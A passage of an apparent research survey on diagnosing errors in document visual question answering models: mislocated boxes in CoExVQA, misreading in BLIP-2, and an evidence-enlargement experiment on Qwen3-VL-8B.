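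Mislocation is by far the more common error in CoExVQA. On DocVQA, 2,601 of its 4,955 answers had an ANLS below 0.5, and for these the boxes covered 13% of the target on average. With that average, at most 13% of the boxes could have contained the whole target, so at least 87% missed some of it. This figure is less certain because some targets are themselves in the wrong place. The group also excludes near misses such as "10,646", which has an ANLS of 0.67. But only 386 answers had an ANLS between 0.5 and 0.75, and their boxes covered only 26% of the target on average.

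Diagnosis is harder in models that see the whole page, because attention on the right line doesn't prove that the answer came from there. The answer itself can help. When Zhang and colleagues asked BLIP-2 about a picture containing the word "moma", it answered "ama". The partial match suggested that the model had found the word but couldn't read it clearly, and enlarging that part of the picture corrected the answer.

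Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, tried enlargement on a larger scale. They turned text passages into page images and found that four models paid nearly as much attention to the evidence when their answers were wrong as when they were right. They then drew the known evidence at 1.5 times its normal size and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again. The results were as follows:

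| | Correct with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the plain page | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong on the plain page | 21.9% | 46.6% |

The model was wrong on 68.5% of the plain pages, so enlargement corrected about a third of its errors. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model often locates the evidence but fails to use it. However, larger print also stands out, so some of the corrections may come from directing the model to the evidence. Enlarging the whole page equally would make the evidence easier to read without marking its location. If that corrected an error, misreading would be a more convincing explanation for it.

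A misplaced box can also mislead when the model writes its coordinates as text. *ConFoThinking* (2026) found that when both the box and the answer were wrong, attention in the layers that combine image and text information still favoured the correct region. It suggests that attention drifts in the later layers, where the model produces the coordinates. Such a model may have found the evidence and then reported the wrong place. In CoExVQA, the decoder receives only what is inside the box, so a wrong box means that the answer was based on the wrong region, whatever the encoder had found.
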